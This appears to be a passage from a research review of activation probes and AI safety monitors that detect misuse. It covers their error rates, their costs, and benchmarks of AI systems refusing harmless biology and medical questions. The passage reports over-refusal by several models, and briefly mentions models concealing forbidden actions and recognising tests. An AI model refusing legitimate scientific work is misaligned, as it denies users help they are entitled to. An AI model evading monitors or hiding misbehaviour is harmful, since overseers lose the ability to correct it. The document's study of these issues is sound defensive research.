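A probe can still pick up information that a text classifier misses. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

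### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only activations from the prompt, taken from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because harmful requests closely resemble those from security professionals. Prompts can also contain up to about a million tokens, and averaging over all of them would dilute the few that matter.

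The probe they selected for further tests therefore looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text. For each window of 10 tokens it computes a weighted average, then takes the highest:

score = maximum over t of [sum of α(j) × v(j)] / [sum of α(j)], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here v(j) measures the evidence of harm at token j, and α(j) is a learned weight for that token. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short prompts. An ordinary attention probe needed long training prompts to reach a similar error, which made it 22 times as expensive to train.

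The researchers chose the threshold by minimizing a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The table compares the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a monitor.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |
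| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The weighted error understates how often each monitor misses attacks. On the hardest test set, the probe missed 42% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

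The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, and its score can determine which prompts the language model checks. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for this score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the error was lower than for either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that combining the two can give a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

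### What the probes learn to detect

These monitors differ in what counts as a positive case. Topic filters are the broadest kind. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier to check whether content is about biology and a stricter one to examine what the first selects. For a biology topic filter, a student's biology homework counts as a positive case.

| Monitor | What the probe reads | What it learns to flag |
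|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | The conversation | Situations with serious consequences, whether or not anyone means harm |
| Kramár and colleagues | The prompt | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The request and the answer as the model writes it | Exchanges with harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

A person who asks what to do after an overdose is in a high-stakes conversation but is not misusing the model. A harmful request may also end in a harmless exchange if the model refuses it, but a probe that reads only prompts cannot show whether the model will refuse.

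Some researchers describe harm probes as reading what a model already knows. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a classifier on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B to recognize harmful content. They report the F1 score, calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. The classifier scored 99% on one dataset, from which the researchers had left out the deliberately adversarial prompts, and 83% and 84% on two others. It ran in under a millisecond. On one of the harder datasets it did better than several separate safety models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on the other it did worse than some of them.

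Khatri and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states already separate harmful from harmless content in a simple way. But their classifier is a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, so it could have learned part of the distinction itself. This hardly matters for monitoring, as long as the classifier labels new cases correctly.

These labels do not record latent hazardous knowledge, because they were assigned from text alone, without access to the model's activations. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the prompts for Gemini, and GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes conversations. In one of the main experiments at Anthropic, the probe learned to predict a text classifier's scores for the exchanges. If a user asks for chlorine's atomic number and the model answers "17", the correct label is harmless, even if "toxic" was active inside the model.

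Training on such labels would discourage a probe from responding to the concept "toxic" if it were equally active in harmful and harmless exchanges. If the concept were more active in harmful exchanges, the probe could learn to give it weight, and the chlorine question might raise the score. In either case the score would estimate harm in the exchange. Hazardous knowledge could be active even when the score was low, because the probe could have learned to give that knowledge no weight.

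A monitor for latent hazardous knowledge would need different training data, labeled with what was active inside the model during each answer. Readouts like those of Yang and colleagues could provide rough labels, at least for single words. But the monitor would flag exchanges in which nobody requested or received anything harmful, so a developer would need another reason to act on its alarms.

### Monitors in production

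Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic now combines several kinds of monitor, some of which produce words instead of a score.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief report on whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The assessment is text that the model writes, so the method is not an activation probe.

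Anthropic has used self-assessment as an additional layer of defence since June 2026. It caught 78% of the Claude Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they do not count harmful conversations that both missed.

Other monitors translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many AI monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

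Lindsey worries mainly about misbehaviour by the model, such as attempts to cover up a forbidden action, and less about users who seek hazardous information. Developers often look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, which may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

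Translating activations into text comes closer than a harm probe to detecting latent knowledge, because nobody has to choose the concept in advance. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark suggested that the model recognized it was being tested, compared with under 1% in real conversations. A description produced during the chlorine question could similarly mention a toxic gas. Such descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic's researchers look for general themes and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

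Natural language autoencoders also require far too much compute to replace probes. They generate hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for every token of a 1,000-token conversation would require generating 300,000 tokens, whereas a linear probe computes one weighted sum per token.

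## Why benign questions set off probes

If naming chlorine activates "toxic" whatever the user wants to know, then "toxic" is active both when a student asks for chlorine's atomic number and when someone asks how to hurt people with the gas. A monitor that detected "toxic" would flag both. Bayes' rule shows how little its alarm would reveal:

odds of harm after an alarm = odds of harm before × P(alarm | harmful) / P(alarm | harmless)

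Suppose a probe fires in 99% of harmful conversations about chlorine and 98% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a detection barely changes the odds that a conversation is harmful. A useful signal has to be common in harmful conversations and rare in harmless ones on the same subject, so it must depend on what the user is asking for.

Even the request may not settle the matter. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label for a request as

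H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I the user's intent, and C the context, such as whether a security analyst has permission to examine a system. A probe has access to intent and context only as far as the text reveals them. If a student and a poisoner type the same words into a new conversation, no probe can tell them apart.

### What probes learn from their training data

Researchers often train harm probes on harmful requests from one dataset and everyday instructions from another. The two sets differ in subject, vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm.

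Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much this matters in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Their probes read the last layer at the last token of the prompt and correctly classified at least 98% of new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually classified more than 95% correctly.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these sentences as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless sentences, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly, so they had evidently learned how the harmful requests were phrased. Individual words also affected the results. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the questions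 in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

The same probes also missed harmful requests, catching only 0 to 43% of those in two datasets that they had not been trained on. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The probes therefore failed to pick up a distinction that these models could make. These datasets are easy to tell apart, however, so the result doesn't show that the models would do as well on borderline requests.

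Maruyama and Pace found signs of the same shortcut in an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong. They tested harm directions at successive stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start, before the model could have learned much about harm. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary reduced the AUROC at those early stages to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Narrower probes have a similar problem. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. They trained each probe on only 10 harmful prompts and 10 ordinary ones. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data from the same sources and 0.65 on a new set of 100 harmful requests and 100 school mathematics problems. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second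 uses the highest of the 55 probe scores for each prompt.

Most errors on new data were harm that the probes missed, so the drop to 0.65 is not evidence of false alarms. Mathematics problems are also an easy test, since they contain no dangerous vocabulary. The words the probes scored highest give more reason to expect false alarms. In one layer, the weapons probe's top ten words included "terrorism", but "the" scored higher. The employment scam probe gave high scores to "website", "say" and "stopped".

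Probes can do better than word counts when they are trained on harmful and benign prompts that share the same alarming words, because they cannot rely on those words alone. XSTest contains both kinds of prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on both halves of XSTest reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, whose prompts came from other authors, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier fell to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes would have blocked about a third of OR-Bench's benign but dangerous-sounding requests.

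### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A direct test of the difficulty compares pairs of requests on the same topic, one for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysis or moderation. Schwarz had language models write such pairs, then reviewed them by hand. The main set has 70 pairs.

The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. Two of the five models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that other developers had modified to change their refusal behaviour.

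| Model | AUROC on ordinary data | AUROC on the pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, while Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40 to 80% of them. The false-alarm rate on one test set therefore depends heavily on the probe and its threshold. A low rate on XSTest is also weak evidence about how often a probe would flag a microbiologist's questions, which share their whole subject with harmful ones rather than just an alarming word.

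The probes detected part of the difference, scoring the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93% of the pairs. But scores also vary from topic to topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 on one topic, and 6 and 4 on another. The harmful request scores higher both times, but any threshold low enough to catch the 6 also flags the 7. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the two error rates averaged 23 to 33%. Other kinds of classifier, trained on the same ordinary data, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

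Training probes on the pairs largely solved the problem in the three models where Schwarz tried it, with average error rates of 4 to 11% on pairs left out of training. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the requests, but so did the text. Word-based classifiers trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.95, and adding activations did not measurably improve them. The language models that wrote the pairs may have worded legitimate requests in a recognizable way.

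Activation probes had a clearer advantage over word-based classifiers when both were trained only on the ordinary data. The word-based classifiers scored 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to chance, while the activation probes scored at least 0.701. Some of what the probes learned about harm carried over to new requests, but too little to set a usable threshold.

### Making the probe wait for more evidence

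He and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at Anthropic, argue that better training data alone isn't enough to prevent false alarms. Anthropic's earlier probe was trained on many harmless technical conversations and still raised them. They attribute part of the problem to the earlier training method's emphasis on the highest scores, which lets a few technical terms decide the result.

Their probe starts from the same quantity as before, s(t), the average score of the latest 16 tokens. It then scores a whole exchange as

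score = average of the 8 highest values of s(t)

so that several windows have to support a verdict of harm. A second change discourages isolated spikes in harmless exchanges. It gives each window a weight p(t) = σ(s(t)/2), which is larger for more suspicious windows, and computes

penalty = [sum of p(t) × (s(t) − μ)²] / [sum of p(t)]

where μ is the average of s(t) under the same weights. The penalty is zero when all windows score alike and grows when a few stand out. The training loss is

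loss = classification error + 0.01 × penalty, for harmless exchanges

and the classification error alone for harmful ones. A harmful exchange can have real evidence in separate places, and applying the penalty there made detection slightly worse.

The eight highest-scoring windows can overlap heavily, because each window starts one token after the previous one and the formula doesn't require the chosen eight to be spread out. A single word appears in 16 consecutive windows. If "toxic" stands out among tokens that all score alike, those 16 windows have the same average, so averaging the top eight gives the same score as using only the highest. Averaging makes more difference when two technical terms happen to fall about 15 tokens apart, because only one or two windows contain both and the others lower the score. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its measured results.

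He and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with larger Qwen3 models as a check. They used three groups of data:

- **Biology:** One test set combined about 7,000 red-team attacks with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The other consisted of in-house conversations about biology, some of which broke the rules.
- **Chemistry:** The probes learned from synthetic requests. The tests used 895 red-team attacks and 3,127 harmless items, including exam questions and real users' questions about chemistry.
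- **High-stakes conversations:** These were the datasets of McKenzie and colleagues.

In the main result, the new method raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes at a false-positive rate of 1%. This appears to be an absolute gain in percentage points, although the abstract's wording could suggest a relative one. The paper also reports a gain of 16.80% in log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-positive rates. That figure is exactly the difference between the new method's score of 82.15 and the old method's 65.35 for Llama on the biology tests.

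| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method from Anthropic | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Earlier method with the spike penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top eight windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top eight windows with the spike penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

These scores are log-space AUROC percentages, averaged over the two biology test sets. Most of the improvement came from using eight windows. For Llama, the final probe roughly matched a language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier. The classifier scored 82.40 and added 344 times as many parameters as the probe did.

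Scores were much lower when the harmless conversations were about biology than when they were ordinary ones from WildChat, which the average doesn't show. With Qwen3, the earlier method scored 86.66 on the WildChat set, and its average of 60.87 implies a score of only about 35 on the biology set. The new method scored 94.07 on WildChat and 66.88 on biology. A version of Google's rolling-window probe, trained on Llama, fell from 93.41 to 19.58. A probe can thus do well on ordinary traffic partly by detecting biology, and then fail when the harmless conversations are also about biology.

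The new method gained only 1.7 to 2.8 points over the earlier one in chemistry, and about one point or less on the high-stakes datasets. With Llama, the new probe scored 99.87 when the harmless items were university and school science questions, and 68.00 when they were real users' chemistry questions. A plain question about an atomic number looks more like the university and school questions, but the distinctive format of exam questions may have helped the probe.

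He and colleagues also built a test for false alarms on technical terms. They took about 64 terms strongly associated with biological harm and had Claude Sonnet 4 place each in 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. They kept the 448 prompts that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated as clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this test than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the earlier one by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, and ranked second among the probes on both models.

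This improvement is far smaller than the headline gain, even though this test is closest to the problem the method was meant to solve. The comparison isn't exact, because a small change in AUROC can accompany a larger change in performance at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The new probe did not flag a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases, though the earlier one did. But most of the probes flagged people asking for advice on a computer game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues report that long expert conversations full of technical terms also remain difficult, because they can produce a steady signal across many windows.

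A probe that reacts to the name of a toxin may be detecting the name, the topic or the recalled fact that the substance is toxic, so false alarms of this kind do not show that the model recalled anything hazardous. The fine-tuned classifier's performance also dropped on the innocent prompts, and Schwarz's word-based classifiers flagged 66 to 80% of the harmless requests in the pairs without using any activations. The topic is a plausible cause, since DeLeeuw found refusal features active in most of a small model's answers to benign biology questions. Replacing the names with invented ones in otherwise identical prompts would help separate these explanations.

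### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. As an illustration with invented figures, take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

precision = (0.90 × 100) / (0.90 × 100 + false-positive rate × 999,900)

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
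|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | about 500 |
| Alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 15.3% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 111 of every 112 alarms are false. Cutting the rate to 0.05% still leaves more than five false alarms for each correct one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.009%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the example assumes that detection stays at 90%, and raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually makes a probe miss more harm.

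How much these false alarms matter depends on what the system does next. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests affects people directly, whereas sending them to a second classifier takes some computing power. The second classifier is therefore an advantage of the two-stage systems at Anthropic and Google.

An average false-positive rate can also hide how unevenly false alarms are distributed. If 10,000 of the million conversations are about microbes or toxins, and all 500 false alarms at the lower rate fall among them, the monitor wrongly flags about 5% of the conversations on those subjects and none of the others. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of traffic refused is also an average, so it doesn't show how often a biologist would be refused.

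### The burden on legitimate biology users

Several evaluations in 2026 measured how often AI systems refuse harmless biology questions. Because they tested whole systems from the outside, they could not show whether a refusal came from the model's own training, a filter on the request or answer, or an activation probe. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, notes that developers now compete on claims of fewer false refusals, without shared evidence for scientific tasks.

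In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 144 benign biology prompts written by experts and 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. They ran each prompt 10 times. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These two also had the highest refusal rates on the dangerous prompts, at 96.4% and 95.5%. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, refused 5.6%.

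The benign prompts that the two Claude models refused clustered in subjects close to hazardous ones, such as general questions about virology, biosafety or the history of risky topics. The benchmark includes many such questions by design, so a refusal rate of about 24% does not mean that the models refuse a quarter of ordinary biology questions. The clustering suggests that many of the mistaken refusals affect people who work on these subjects, including those responsible for biosafety.

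Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found higher refusal rates with other questions. On a public dataset of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. Another test used 104 matched pairs of benign and adversarially framed questions. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished between them, refusing 92 of the adversarial questions, but it still refused 31 of the benign ones (about 30%). Experts had not independently confirmed the labels in either dataset, so some of these refusals may not be clear mistakes.

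The largest effects appear in Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They asked Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, questions from eight medical benchmarks, once each. It refused a substantial share on six of them:

| Benchmark | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 99.4% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 41.5% |
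| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 20.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, questions with images | 8.0% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the three text exams, and none on RareBench. Of the MedQA questions Fable 5 refused, 92.3% concerned basic science, such as anatomy and physiology, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. Removing the instruction to act as a clinical assistant from the RareBench prompts led to answers in only 9.3% of the refused cases.

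A broad biology filter seems to have caused these refusals. On the text questions from MedXpertQA, 87.2% of the refusals contained no text, which fits a filter that blocked the model before it wrote anything. The rest contained substantial medical reasoning that the system had stopped. But Okonkwo and colleagues could not identify the cause. They note that Anthropic describes a classifier for dangerous biology and chemistry, which it says is triggered in under 5% of sessions. Exam questions are not a sample of real sessions, so both sets of figures could be accurate.

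Stricter safeguards don't always make a system less useful for biology. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July 2026. Between the tests, its refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of benign prompts it answered changed by at most about two percentage points. Google appears to have changed the safeguards around the model, because the second test recorded refusals from the API (the interface programs use to reach the model) and the first recorded none. The results don't show whether those safeguards included an activation probe.
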